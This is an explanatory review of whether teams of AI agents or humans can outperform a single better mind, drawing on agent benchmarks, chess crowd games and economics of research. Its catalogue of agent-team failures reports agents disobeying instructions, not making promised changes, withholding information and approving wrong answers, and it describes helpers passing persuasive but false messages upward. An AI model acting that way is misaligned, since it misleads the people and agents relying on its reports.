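In 2022, the AI safety researcher John Wentworth argued that people are bad at dividing mental work, and that anyone who has worked in a company should know this. Suppose a business owner and a lawyer write a contract together. Wentworth expects that an owner who is also a legal expert would write a much better one. An owner without that expertise may leave out legally important details without realizing they matter, and the lawyer may not think to ask about them. People have had centuries to solve this problem and could make plenty of money by doing so, but they haven't found a good general solution.

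One reply is that companies suffer from selfish employees, whereas copies of one person would share aims. Wentworth answers that start-ups of about 20 people who were honestly trying to help one another still had plenty of trouble coordinating. He also sees a danger that grows as the tree of helpers gets larger. A helper far down might ignore the question and reply that the person at the top urgently needs to know something else. If the message is persuasive enough, each person passes it upward, even if it is wrong. With a million people writing messages, those that reach the top may be the most persuasive rather than the most accurate.

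Another reply is that large groups do things no individual could, even if they waste a lot of effort. Christiano and colleagues make a similar point about training. If ten copies of a model working together do only 10% better than one copy, the model still has something better than itself to imitate. Ten rounds of 10% gains would make it about 2.6 times as good. But if the person can't find a useful way to split harder questions after the third round, progress stops there.

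Wentworth sets a high standard because he is asking whether this method could make AI safe in general, which would require most real problems to split well into smaller questions. Building a system that can only do AI research would require this of a much narrower range of problems.

### Ideas that need one head

An engineer discussing Wentworth's argument described projects on which about ten people spent much of their time explaining things to one another, until each understood a good part of the others' work. Sometimes the best solution to a problem with a laser was to change the algorithm. The engineer thought such a project would collapse if 100 people, each with a tenth of the time, replaced the ten.

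A tree can still solve some problems that need an insight. Suppose you remove two opposite corners from a chessboard and try to cover the remaining 62 squares with 31 dominoes. Dividing the board into regions produces a huge number of smaller questions, because dominoes can lie across the borders. But the missing corners are the same colour, so 32 squares of one colour remain and 30 of the other. Each domino covers one square of each colour, so 31 dominoes can't cover them. The person at the top could ask a thousand people to look for a reason why it is impossible, and if one of them noticed the colours, anyone could check the argument in a minute.

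The laser problem is harder because the solution occurs only to someone who knows about both the laser and the algorithm. The top person can't ask the right question without already suspecting the answer. If one assistant learns everything about the laser and another learns everything about the algorithm, each may give a perfect report without either seeing the connection. Giving both subjects to the same assistant can get around this, but only if that assistant has time to learn both.

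### Models that ask and answer

Language models can now do both the splitting and the answering. In an early attempt at Ought, models that split up complex web questions got 30% of them right. Meyerson and colleagues' models did much better when they split up multiplication problems, but many textbooks explain how to do long multiplication.

Debate is a harder test of whether small, checkable pieces can help a judge with a problem too difficult for the judge alone. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) reports weak results. In one experiment, training models to debate improved the judge's accuracy by only about 4%. In many experiments, the debaters have information that the judge doesn't, so they can help simply by passing on facts. That doesn't show that they can help a weaker judge follow reasoning it couldn't do alone. When the judge was a weaker language model with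 the same information as the debaters, debate was not significantly better than asking the judge directly.

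## What teams of AI agents have achieved

Ought needed volunteers, special software and months of trials to test whether people could share out a hard problem. Anyone can now try this with language models in an afternoon. *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (Lyu, Yin and Zhang, 2026) notes that in coding products such as OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, a user only has to add a sentence to a request, and the agent may hand parts of the job to copies of itself. Finding out whether the team did better than one agent would have is harder, because a team usually uses several times as much computing, and a single agent might have done just as well with the same amount.

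### Three ways to arrange a team

In the most common design, a lead agent divides the task among helpers. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system*, from June 2025, describes a team that answers questions by searching the web. The lead writes a plan and starts several helpers, giving each one an objective, a format for its answer, advice on which tools to use and the limits of its task. The helpers search separately and send back summaries. The lead then starts more helpers or writes the final answer.

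A helper has only the lead's instructions to work from. In early versions, the lead sent instructions as brief as "research the semiconductor shortage". One helper studied the 2021 car chip shortage, while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains. The lead also had to wait for all its current helpers to finish, and couldn't redirect one that had gone wrong.

In a second design, several agents each work independently on the whole task. They pass on only their answers, and a program counts votes or another model picks the best one. The agents never communicate, so they can't misunderstand each other, but they duplicate work and often make the same mistakes.

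In the third design, the agents share a code base, the collection of files that makes up a program, and communicate largely by changing it. Each agent edits its own copy. Software called Git then merges the changes and flags places where two agents have edited the same lines, but it doesn't check whether the changes work together. If one agent starts storing prices in cents while another writes code that treats them as dollars, the files may merge without warning and the prices will be wrong.

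*CooperBench* (2026) measures the harm from such clashes. In each of its more than 600 tasks, two agents add different features to the same program. On average, the pairs succeeded 30% less often than a single agent that built both features. According to *AECP* (2026), the CooperBench researchers found three recurring causes. Some agents ignored what their partner had told them, some didn't make changes they had promised, and some never exchanged the information they needed for a joint decision. In the first two cases the message had arrived, so a better messaging system would not have helped.

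Agents that don't know about each other do worse still. *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (2026) includes tasks with contradictory requirements. A single agent that knew all the requirements and could run the tests succeeded 98% of the time. Agents that worked in parallel and each knew only one requirement succeeded 38% of the time, even with the tests. Across the whole study, much of the gap disappeared when the agents worked in turn, with one hand-off between them, using about the same number of tokens. But taking turns is slower, and speed is a main reason for having a team. It would also be impractical with hundreds of agents.

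### A catalogue of failures

In 2025, Mert Cemri and colleagues published a catalogue of how teams of AI agents fail. According to *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026), it sorts 1,642 records of teams at work, from seven software frameworks, into 14 kinds of failure. These fall into three groups: faults in the system's design, misalignment between agents, and poor checking of the result. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) uses the same catalogue and names some of the failures, such as disobeying instructions, guessing instead of asking about something unclear, ignoring another agent's contribution, stopping too early, and approving a wrong answer.

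Many of these problems would be familiar to anyone who has worked in an office. Cemri's team made the same comparison. In a passage quoted in *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026), they say that better models alone won't be enough because "even organizations of sophisticated individuals can fail catastrophically" if the structure is flawed. But the team had tried clearer roles and better coordination in an early version of the study, and *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) reports that these were not enough either.

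More capable models don't always cooperate better. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, a 2026 conference paper, describes groups of agents that were told to maximise the group's revenue and lost nothing by helping each other. OpenAI's o3 reached 17% of the best possible result, while the weaker o3-mini reached 50%. Several capable models withheld information although they gained nothing by it. Small rewards for sharing helped these models, while explicit procedures helped the less competent ones. Both OpenAI models are old by the standards of late 2026, so the ranking may no longer hold, but the result shows that builders can't assume individually capable agents will work well together.

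### What the extra agents cost

A team of AI research agents built by Anthropic, with Claude Opus 4 as the lead and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 as helpers, beat Claude Opus 4 working alone by 90.2% on the company's own set of research questions. One task was to find every board member of the information technology companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American firms. The team found the answers by dividing the work among its helpers, while the single agent searched for one thing after another and failed.

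The team also used far more computing power. Anthropic reports that a single agent typically uses about 4 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, and a team about 15 times as many, or nearly four times as many as one agent. On a separate test of finding obscure facts online, token use alone accounted for 80% of the variation in scores. Anthropic concludes that teams work mainly because they "help spend enough tokens to solve the problem".

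A single agent might not have been able to do four times as much work. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context, and a long search may fill it. Each helper has its own context. Still, the 90% figure doesn't separate the benefit of dividing the work from the benefit of doing more of it.

### Dividing the same budget

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, tried to separate the two. They compared a single agent with four kinds of team, using the same tools, instructions and limit on total working rounds. In one kind, the agents worked independently and a program joined their answers together without a vote. The others were a lead agent with helpers, a group of agents that debated one another, and a lead agent whose helpers could also talk among themselves. With up to nine models and six tests, this made 260 combinations.

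| Task | One agent's average score | Change with a team, depending on its design |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% to +81% |
| Finding information on the web | 31.8% | −35% to +9% |
| Office tasks with many tools | 62.9% | −11% to +6% |
| Running a computer by typed commands | 34.4% | −19% to +2% |
| Fixing faults in software | 52.2% | −15% to −2% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | −70% to −39% |

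The changes are relative to the single agent's score, so a gain of 81% in financial analysis means a rise from 34.9% to 63.1%. The average change across all the tests was almost zero (−0.3%), but that depends on which tests the researchers chose, so the range is more useful.

Financial analysis is easy to divide among agents, since one can read the news about a merger while another reads the companies' filings and a third looks at the effect on their operations. The Minecraft tasks don't divide this way. To make a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone into place and crafted the wall. A team gave the recipe to one agent, the list of available materials to a second and the crafting to a third, though only the crafting needed to be a separate job. The team spent effort on messages about who would do what, while the single agent spent that effort on the task.

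Teams tended not to help once a single agent could solve about 45% of the tasks. Kim and colleagues describe this as a practical rule, not a universal law, in *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*, a later version of the study. The rule predicted whether a team would help in 15 of 16 further cases, although each case included only 20 tasks.

Yang and Shi (2026), in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, tested the 45% rule on customer service, with a language model playing the customer. Their team had one agent to plan and talk to the customer, one to read and change the database, and one to advise on company policy. They limited how many tokens the team could write, based on how many a single agent used. The team did worse than the single agent in 12 of 13 valid comparisons and tied in the other. In the main analysis, it scored 28 percentage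 points lower on average. It also lost in the two cases where the rule predicted a gain. When the researchers removed the token limit in those cases, the team at best matched the single agent while using 5.5 times as many tokens.

Part of that result comes from a poorly built team. The planner never saw descriptions of the database tools, and the database agent carried out exactly as written only about a quarter of its orders to change records. Yang and Shi report these problems and prepared a fix, but didn't rerun the full experiment with it. Their result is therefore better evidence that a careless division of work is harmful than that teams can't serve customers.

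### Why one agent has an advantage

There is a mathematical reason to expect a single agent to do well on a fixed budget. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, set it out as follows. Let Y be the right answer, C everything an agent has read and worked out, and M the message it writes for the next agent. The message comes entirely from C, so it can't contain more information about the answer than C does:

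I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

Here *I* measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. An agent that makes perfect use of C therefore does at least as well as any agent that sees only M. Summaries usually leave something out, and the agent writing one may not know what the next agent will need. Ought's volunteers lost information in the same way when they passed on their notes.

Tran and Kiela tested this on questions that require several facts in sequence, such as where the founder of the company that made a particular car went to school. They gave one agent and five kinds of team the same limit on reasoning tokens. With 1,000 tokens, the single agent averaged 41.8% and the best kind of team averaged 38.8%. With 10,000, the gap narrowed to 42.6% against 42.3%. Teams did better with 100 tokens, but that is too few for a single agent or a team to reason usefully.

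The inequality assumes that an agent uses its context perfectly, but real models don't. When the researchers replaced 70% of the tokens in the context with random ones, a team that worked step by step did better than the single agent. The inequality also doesn't apply when a helper gives the lead new information, such as a summary of a document the lead hasn't opened. That may be why teams do well at financial analysis and broad web searches, where most of the work is finding information.

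### Building whole programs

Software is a harder case because agents have to discover things and also fit their work together. Lyu and colleagues used ProgramBench, in which an agent has to write a program that behaves the same way as an existing one, which it can run but whose code it can't read. Hidden tests measure how closely the two match. On 30 randomly chosen tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol passed 76.2% of the tests alone and 77.4% when it could use helpers, at 3.2 times the cost. Across three versions of the model and a second set of tasks, helpers added about 1 to 5 percentage points and multiplied the cost by 2.6 to 3.8.

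For the same money, a single agent did as well as a team or better. At $3 per task, the single agent had passed an average of 68% of the tests, while the teams had passed none. The teams had not yet connected their separate pieces into a working program, which the tests require.

Helpers made a bigger difference on a set of 16 hard tasks. Lyu and colleagues suspected this was partly because single agents stopped too early, as soon as their own checks passed. So they added one sentence to the single agent's instructions, telling it to try every part of the original program before writing any code, and then to check each behaviour it had recorded.

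| Model | One agent's score | Gain from helpers | Gain from the added sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 56.4% | 8.8 points | 6.7 points |
| GPT-6 Sol | 55.5% | 6.0 points | 0.8 points |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 73.5% | 2.8 points | −1.5 points |

With GPT-5.6 Sol, the sentence provided most of the benefit of the helpers and raised the cost by 50% instead of 275%. GPT-6.1 Sol already worked for more than an hour before stopping, about twice as long as GPT-5.6 Sol, so the sentence and the helpers both improved its results less.

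It is unclear whether better models need teams less. The fall from 8.8 points to 2.8 suggests that they do, but on the ten hard tasks in the random sample, the typical gain from helpers rose over the same three models, from 2.0 points to 5.6 and then 8.4. Neither trend is reliable, because two runs of the same setup differed by about 7 points on average.

Teams of agents do better against a single agent when the job is very long. Lyu and colleagues had agents work on three hard tasks until they had used a budget of up to 20 hours. For the same money, the team finished clearly ahead of the single agent on one task, slightly ahead on another and behind on the third. Long conversations seemed to hold the single agent back. One agent spent an hour checking how its program coloured code, the only unfinished item in its notes, and six hours later the program still passed exactly the same tests.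 When the researchers cleared a single agent's conversation every three hours and let it continue from the existing code, it made faster early progress in all six comparisons. This helped about as much as a new team of helpers would have for the same cost.

In *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents*, Samway, D'souza and colleagues (2026) studied which jobs a lead agent should give to helper agents. Their teams beat single agents on ProgramBench but cost three to seven times as much, and the study didn't compare them at equal budgets. Helpers were most useful before any code was written, when they explored the original program and reported how it behaved. A lead agent that used helpers only for this did as well as one that used them throughout, at half the cost.

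Helpers that only explore can also run on a cheaper model. A strong lead agent with 16 helpers running the much cheaper GPT-5.6 Luna came within 1.4 points of a team of only strong models, at 70% lower cost. But when the cheaper helpers wrote code, the team did worse than the lead working alone. Letting agents message each other while they worked made no clear difference to the stronger teams and harmed the weakest.

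### A thousand agents for six hours

*Agensh* (2026), by Zhan, Song and colleagues at Microsoft, describes a team with no lead agent. Every agent has the same instructions. Each one reads what the others have done, announces which piece it will take, completes and checks it, merges it into the shared code, and starts again. The researchers gave teams of different sizes six hours on the five hardest ProgramBench tasks. A single agent passed 19.3% of the tests on average, 8 agents passed 20.7%, 32 passed 26.5% and 128 passed 28.8%.

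On one task, rebuilding the document converter pandoc, the score rose from 33.9% with one agent to 50.9% with 128 and 55.1% with 1,024. Each doubling added about 2.4 points on average up to 128 agents, and about 1.4 points after that.

The larger teams developed some division of labour without anyone telling them to. With 128 agents, some chose reviewers who had relevant experience, and two worked out a code-merging procedure that others then copied. With 1,024, several specialised in merging other agents' work.

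This comparison gives the team and the single agent the same amount of time, but not the same amount of computing. A thousand agents working for six hours do as many agent-hours as one agent working for more than eight months. Nobody has tried running a single agent for that long, and it might get stuck well before the end. Comparing them over equal time is still right for someone who needs a result today and can't wait months for a single agent.

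### The compiler that 16 agents wrote

In February 2026, Anthropic researcher Nicholas Carlini reported in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* that 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 had written a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions a processor can carry out. They produced 100,000 lines of code in two weeks, over nearly 2,000 sessions and without internet access, for just under $20,000. The compiler could build the Linux operating system for three kinds of processor and passed 99% of the tests in most standard test collections.

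There was no lead agent. To claim a job, an agent wrote a text file with the job's name, and Git stopped a second agent from claiming it. Each session began with an empty conversation, so the agents kept notes on progress and failed attempts for the next session. This is much like Ought's relay, in which 41 people took ten-minute turns at one puzzle and failed to finish it. But the agents could read far more than a person can in ten minutes, and automatic tests showed them what still didn't work.

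Carlini wrote none of the compiler himself and spent most of his effort on those tests. He says the verifier has to be nearly perfect, or the agents will solve the wrong problem. Late in the project, new features kept breaking old ones, so he added stricter checks that every change had to pass.

Carlini also had to divide the hardest job himself. While hundreds of separate tests were failing, each agent could pick a different one. But compiling Linux was a single task, so all 16 agents hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's work. Carlini then compiled most of Linux with GCC, an established compiler, and only a random selection of files with the new one. If the result failed, the new compiler had mishandled something in that selection. This let the agents look for different bugs in different files.

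The finished compiler had serious defects. The code it produced ran more slowly than GCC's did with optimisation turned off. The parts that turn its output into a finished program still had bugs. Starting Linux on an ordinary PC requires a piece of code smaller than 32 kilobytes, but the compiler's version was over 60, so it called GCC for that step. When Carlini tried to fix these problems, new changes often broke something that had worked, and he concluded that the project had nearly reached the model's limits.

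Chris Lattner, who created the widely used compiler system LLVM, reviewed the code. Willison (2026), in *The Claude C Compiler*, reports that Lattner was generally impressed and that he sees AI coding as automating implementation, which makes design and judgement more important. That fits this project, in which the agents implemented a well-understood kind of program and a person decided how to tell whether it worked. The project shows that a team of agents can build a compiler, but Carlini didn't test whether a single agent could have done so on the same budget.

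### Several voices in one model

Some of what a team does may already happen inside a single model. Reasoning models are language models trained to write out a long chain of thought before they answer. *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (2026) proposes that these models have learned to imitate a discussion among several people. A chain of thought might contain a suggested method, an objection to it, and then an attempt at something else.

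The paper gives two reasons to think that such exchanges help models, rather than being only a habit learned from human writing. When researchers rewarded models only for correct answers, the models began to write more conversationally. And models that first trained on example conversations then improved faster than models that trained on monologues. The second result is stronger evidence, because a habit can spread during training without causing the improvement.

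In *The Society of Mind* (1986), Minsky tried to explain how intelligence could come from unintelligent parts. He argued that a mind is a society of many small processes, which he also called agents. In his best-known example, a process called Builder makes a tower of blocks. Builder can't detect blocks itself and only switches on other processes, such as Add, which in turn switches on Find, Get and Put. These simpler processes do their jobs without any information about the tower, as when Find locates a block.

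The voices in a reasoning model are a different kind of part from Builder and Find. Each can draw on all the information in the model, so together they are more like a committee. Debate among the voices may explain how a capable model reaches better answers, but not where its abilities came from.

They also make it harder to say what counts as one mind, because counting voices or programs doesn't settle it. Lyu and colleagues' single agent lost its memory of the conversation every three hours, so it worked much like a series of different workers reading one another's notes. For a system designer, it is more useful to ask how much information the parts share and how different their mistakes are. The voices in one chain of thought probably miss the same things, as copies of a model do, but they all have access to everything written so far, while copies in separate conversations have to exchange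 summaries. Human specialists communicate even less efficiently, but are more likely to notice different things.

### A network of narrower agents

Nenad Tomašev and colleagues argue in *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do nearly everything a person can, may first appear as a "patchwork" of many agents rather than the single system most predictions assume. None of the agents would be generally intelligent, but they would have complementary skills and different tools, and general ability would come from the way they pass work to one another. They compare this with companies, and with financial markets, where prices combine what many traders know although no trader knows all of it.

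Part of their case is that a narrow specialist may be cheaper than a large general model for some jobs. Access matters too, since a hospital might let one agent read patients' records and a laboratory might let another run its equipment, but neither would necessarily let an outside model do both. If such a network became generally capable, nobody would have built it as a single product, so developers who test each agent separately could miss what the agents can do together. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026), which proposes rules for economies of AI agents, acknowledges that its own design cannot detect this.

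The measurements so far mostly favour a single model over a team. A general model keeps everything it has learned about a task in one place, and it usually does as well as a team on the same budget. Improving the model can also help more than adding others. In Samway and colleagues' experiments, replacing a weak lead model with a medium one raised the team's score by 20.9%, and replacing the medium lead with a strong one raised it by another 15.4%, with the same cheap helpers each time. The team with the medium lead scored 10.3% lower than the strong model working alone.

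But these experiments don't test the patchwork idea directly. Most of the teams consisted of copies of one general model, and Samway's cheap helpers were weaker than their lead at the same kind of work rather than better at something else. A fair test would compare a team of specialists, each with knowledge or abilities the others lack, with one general model that has the same tools and amount of computing. If the general model also had access to the hospital's records and the laboratory's equipment, the network would lose one of its main advantages. Whether anyone would give a single model that much access depends on institutions as much as on the model's intelligence.

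## Whether many ordinary minds can match one better mind

Most of the agent teams in the last section competed against a single copy of the same model. Competing against one mind that is better than any member of the team is harder. If greater numbers can make up the difference, anyone who can build human-level components can reach superintelligence by adding more of them. Otherwise, a large team may still be useful, but reaching superintelligence will eventually require building a better mind.

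### Brains and civilisation

In November 2017 the AI researcher François Chollet argued in *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion* that people overrate individual brains. A gifted person born 10,000 years ago probably spoke one language with fewer than 5,000 words, never learned to read, and faced few problems that needed a great mind. In his view, most human intelligence is now outside our heads, in books, computers, mathematics and science. He argues that no single person could build an AI smarter than people, though civilisation might, and concludes that such an AI couldn't build a better one by itself either.

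Eliezer Yudkowsky answered the essay passage by passage in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). He argued that chimpanzees also depend on their surroundings and companions, yet humans got much further because they have better brains. He also pointed to the board game Go, which people had studied for many generations. The program AlphaGo Zero surpassed their accumulated knowledge in three days by playing against itself. Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, so this result is weak evidence about scientific research. But it is a counterexample to the general rule that no single system can get further than civilisation has.

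Another of Yudkowsky's examples supports Chollet's argument more than his own. Someone in 1517 who saw the design of an air conditioner could not have recognised it as a way to cool a house, because nobody yet knew how pressure affects temperature. People today have the same brains as people in 1517, but they can understand the design because they have the results of five centuries of work by many people.

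Some writers say that companies or markets are already superintelligences. The science fiction writer Ted Chiang compared superintelligent AI to runaway capitalism, since both pursue one goal and ignore everything else people value. In *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018), Scott Alexander of the blog Slate Star Codex calls this a good point, but adds that evolution pursues reproduction just as relentlessly. Evolution doesn't think, so relentlessness is a poor sign of intelligence. Alexander had already argued in *Things That Are Not Superintelligences* (2015) that no number of ordinary thinkers can match an exceptional one. Bostrom's idea of a quality superintelligence also depends on some work being impossible to do just by adding people.

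In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), the physicist David Deutsch argues that people are universal explainers, able to understand anything that can be understood. In his view, a machine might think faster or remember more, but it could not have ideas that people are in principle unable to understand.

Even if Deutsch is right, universality doesn't limit how much time or memory an explanation takes. A clerk with a pencil can run any program, but all of humanity would need most of a year to work out one short answer from a language model by hand. Likewise, someone who lives for 80 years can't learn an explanation that takes 500, even with a universal mind. Five hundred people could each learn a year's worth, but none of them would understand the whole explanation. Bostrom's definition covers work that people cannot do in practice, so he and Deutsch could both be right.

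### Kasparov against 50,000 people

Chess allows a direct contest between many players and one better player. In 1999 Garry Kasparov, the highest-rated player in the world, played White in an internet game against more than 50,000 people from over 75 countries. For each of Black's moves, four experts aged 14 to 19 could publish recommendations. The public then had 18 hours to discuss the position and vote, and Black played the move with the most votes. Kasparov won after 62 moves and four months.

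In his reply to Chollet, Yudkowsky takes this as evidence that people "don't agglomerate very efficiently", since one brain beat thousands of others. That is a fair point, but the game was very close. Kasparov said he had never put so much effort into any other game. Later computer analysis showed that the World could have drawn until its 54th move, when it chose a losing pawn advance.

The game also wasn't really one player against 50,000. Kasparov consulted two assistants and read the World's public discussions. One of the World's four experts, 15-year-old Irina Krush, collected everyone's suggestions and refutations in a single branching record of possible moves. Players much stronger than Krush sent her their ideas, and the voters followed her recommendation on every move from the 10th to the 50th. Many voters also used chess programs, which helped for most of the game but were useless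 in the endgame. An earlier crowd of internet voters, without official analysts, had lost easily to Anatoly Karpov in 1996.

The World's best move came on move 10, when Krush found a queen move that nobody had played in any recorded game. She persuaded another expert to recommend it too, people argued about it on the forum, and it won 53% of the vote. Thousands of others only had to recognise that her idea was good. A vote without discussion would probably have missed the move, because few people would have thought of it on their own.

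### Carlsen against 143,000

In 2025 Magnus Carlsen, the world's top-ranked player, played more than 143,000 members of the website Chess.com. The game was Chess960, in which the pieces behind the pawns start in a partly random arrangement, so nobody could rely on memorised openings. The World again had Black, and voted on one move every 24 hours. In *Announcing*, its preview of the match, Chess.com predicted that Carlsen would win "by a wide margin", as the former champion Viswanathan Anand had beaten nearly 70,000 players the year before.

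Instead, the World forced a draw after 32 moves. Carlsen thought he had been slightly better early on, but said that then "they didn't give me a single chance" (TarjeiJS, *Magnus Carlsen Held To Draw By 143,000 Players*). The players cast 508,000 votes, or about 16,000 per move, so roughly one player in nine voted on a typical move.

The World nearly lost the game on move five, when 35% of voters chose a bishop move that would have given away a piece, only 700 votes short of winning the vote. In *Magnus Vs. The World Update*, Dane Mattson (posting as Fischwitsch), one of the World's five coaches, explains that early voters rushed towards any move that attacked Carlsen's queen, and the coaches had to organise support for an alternative before time ran out. They started by listing moves to avoid, and at one point memes may have helped as much as analysis. On move 12 the voters pushed a pawn,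 which the coaches had been warning against for most of the game. Carlsen was pleased at first, then realised that it was a good move.

Chess programs probably mattered less than in 1999. The site's general rules (*Cheating And Fair Play On Chess.com*) forbid using them during a game, though it is hard to be sure everyone obeyed. Expert help mattered a good deal. According to *Announcing Your Coaches For Magnus Carlsen Vs. The World*, the coaches were to give regular analysis, more like the 1999 game than the one against Anand. The crowd also included strong players. Michigan Public's *Team World manages a draw in marathon chess showdown* (2025) quotes one of them, the American national master Craig Clawitter, as unsurprised by the result.

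A draw with Black against the best player in the world is an excellent result for a crowd of mostly ordinary players. But it is only one game, and the five coaches might have drawn without the other 143,000 players. To find out, the same coaches would have to play Carlsen many times without the crowd. Carlsen is also human, and the gap between a strong amateur and him may be small compared with the gap between him and a superintelligence. We can't tell from these games whether a large crowd could close the larger gap.

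### Whether groups have an IQ

People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists summarise this tendency as a general factor of intelligence. In 2010 Anita Woolley and four colleagues reported a similar pattern in 192 small groups given a range of tasks, including puzzles, brainstorming and negotiation. Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on the rest, and a single factor accounted for about 43% of the variation in their scores.

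This collective intelligence factor also predicted how well groups did on a separate task. According to *A recipe for dyadic collective intelligence for well-structured tasks*, the correlation was 0.52 when the task was playing checkers on a computer and 0.28 when it was designing a building. The factor's correlation with the members' average intelligence was only 0.15. Groups scored higher on the factor if their members shared speaking turns more equally and were better at reading emotions from photographs of eyes.

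In 2021 Christoph Riedl, Woolley and others combined 22 of their own studies, covering 5,279 people in 1,356 groups, and found that the factor accounted for 44% of the differences. But Rowe, Hattie and Munro (2024) object in *High-performing teams* that this analysis left out other researchers' published studies, most of which reached different conclusions.

An independent review from the same year, *g versus c* by Rowe, Hattie and Hester (2021), was much less favourable. It found that Woolley and her collaborators had reproduced the factor in every attempt, but no one else had fully reproduced it. Across 857 groups, the factor's correlation with performance on other tasks was 0.26. The correlation for members' average intelligence was only 0.06, which seems to favour Woolley, but that figure came from five samples. Three earlier and larger reviews had put it at 0.28 on average, slightly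 above the collective factor's 0.26. About 80% of the studies were too small to detect such correlations reliably.

In Rowe, Hattie and Munro's own test, with 85 students in 29 groups, two factors fitted the results better than one, but the sample is too small to settle the question. Some groups do seem to work together better than others, but the evidence that a group has an IQ separate from its members' is much weaker.

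The factor compares groups with one another, not with individuals. Someone choosing between more components and a better one needs to know how a group of three compares with one person who is cleverer than any of them.

### Work that has to wait

The computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out in 1967 that adding processors speeds up only the part of a job that they can share. If a fraction s of the work has to happen in sequence, N workers finish the job faster than one by a factor of:

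1 ÷ (s + (1 − s) ÷ N)

This is Amdahl's law. As N grows, the second term shrinks towards zero, so the speed-up can never exceed 1 ÷ s. If 10% of a job is sequential, the job can run at most ten times faster.

If a report takes one person 100 hours, and 10 of those hours have to happen in sequence, adding more workers soon has almost no effect because they can't split those 10 hours between them. A single faster worker would speed up all 100 hours of work.

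| Number of workers, or how many times faster one worker is | Many workers at normal speed | One faster worker |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 hours | 100 hours |
| 10 | 19 hours | 10 hours |
| 100 | 10.9 hours | 1 hour |
| 1,000 | 10.1 hours | 6 minutes |

Amdahl's law is less limiting than it sounds, because large groups usually take on larger jobs. Suppose a project has the same 10 hours of sequential work but 90,000 hours that people can share. A thousand workers finish it in 100 hours, about 900 times as fast as one. Thousands of engineers can therefore usefully work on an airliner, though not on a two-page letter.

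Workers also have to talk to each other. In a group of n people, everyone has n − 1 colleagues, and counting each pair once gives:

n(n − 1) ÷ 2 links

A group of n people has n(n − 1)/2 links between pairs, which is 10 for five people, 1,225 for 50 and 124,750 for 500. Fred Brooks used this formula in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) to help explain why adding programmers to a late software project makes it later.

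Suppose everyone works 40 hours a week and has to spend half an hour with each colleague. The hours left for the work itself are:

n × (40 − 0.5 × (n − 1))

This total is highest with 40 or 41 people, who together do 820 hours of work, as much as 20.5 people would do without meetings. Adding more people reduces the total, and a group of 81 spends all its time talking.

Organisations avoid this by limiting who talks to whom. If each person reports to one boss, 500 people need only 499 links. But a message may then pass through several people, each of whom can leave out something important. A shared record is often better. Krush's record of moves let thousands of people contribute without reading one another's messages, though somebody had to keep it up to date.

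### More researchers, fewer ideas each

Research is the most important case for the assembly claim, because in its modest version a collective only has to be good enough at AI research to build something better. Economists often assume that if L researchers work at the same time, the number of new ideas they produce is proportional to:

L^λ

Here λ (lambda) is usually between 0 and 1. If it is 1, twice as many researchers have twice as many ideas. If it is 0.5, a hundred times as many researchers have only ten times as many ideas, mainly because several of them often make the same discovery.

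In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom and three other economists tracked the returns to research over time by dividing a field's rate of improvement by its number of researchers, which they estimated from research spending. For decades, the number of transistors on a computer chip doubled about every two years. Keeping up that pace took more than 18 times as many researchers by the 2010s as in the early 1970s, so each one contributed about an eighteenth as much. Across the American economy, they found that research effort had risen 23-fold since the 1930s while output per researcher had fallen 41-fold.

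The result depends on what counts as an equal amount of progress. Bloom and colleagues count every doubling equally, although going from a billion transistors to two billion adds far more of them than going from a thousand to two thousand. Counting the transistors added would instead show that researchers had become enormously more productive. Percentage growth is a sensible measure for an economy, but doublings need not all be equally hard to achieve.

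Duplicated effort could explain part of the fall. If λ is 0.5, 18 times as many researchers should have produced about 4.2 times as many ideas. But the rate of improvement stayed the same, so it must be that either each step needed about 4.2 times as many ideas or ideas became harder to find.

### Why the returns fell

Participants in the discussion under *Superintelligence 5* disagree about the reason. One counted significant advances in science and technology using four lists, and found that the number per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000. He blames the way science is organised. In his view, scientists can read only so many papers, so most discoveries go unnoticed, and adding scientists increases the number of papers faster than the number that get read.

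But lists of great advances are a doubtful measure, because people may remember about the same number of breakthroughs from each period regardless of how many there were. The same participant remarks elsewhere that we tend to pick the most impressive achievement of each generation and call whoever did it an Einstein.

Others think that earlier scientists made the easy discoveries. One of them, who works on graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick, says this happened in his field within a few years. The discoverers won a Nobel Prize for making some graphene, attaching a few wires and taking measurements. Later, the clearest way to publish a paper was to stack several materials in perfectly clean layers and put wires in exact positions. He had done one of the simple experiments himself, so nobody else could be the first to do it. The organisational explanation also seems to imply that science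 would keep up its present pace if it shrank to its size in the 1700s, and he questions whether it would.

Chollet suggests as a third reason that new researchers have more to learn before they can contribute, and then know a narrower field. Yudkowsky broadly agrees that recent science has been slow, but blames bureaucracy. These explanations could all be partly true, and one participant complains that the known facts fit all of them. The graphene story is still hard to explain away, since better management would not have made the simple experiment available to discover again.

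### What changes for fast copies

The explanations matter because a team of identical digital minds would escape some of these limits. The clearest example is training, since copies don't each have to go through school. If the length of education is what holds science back, copying would remove most of the problem.

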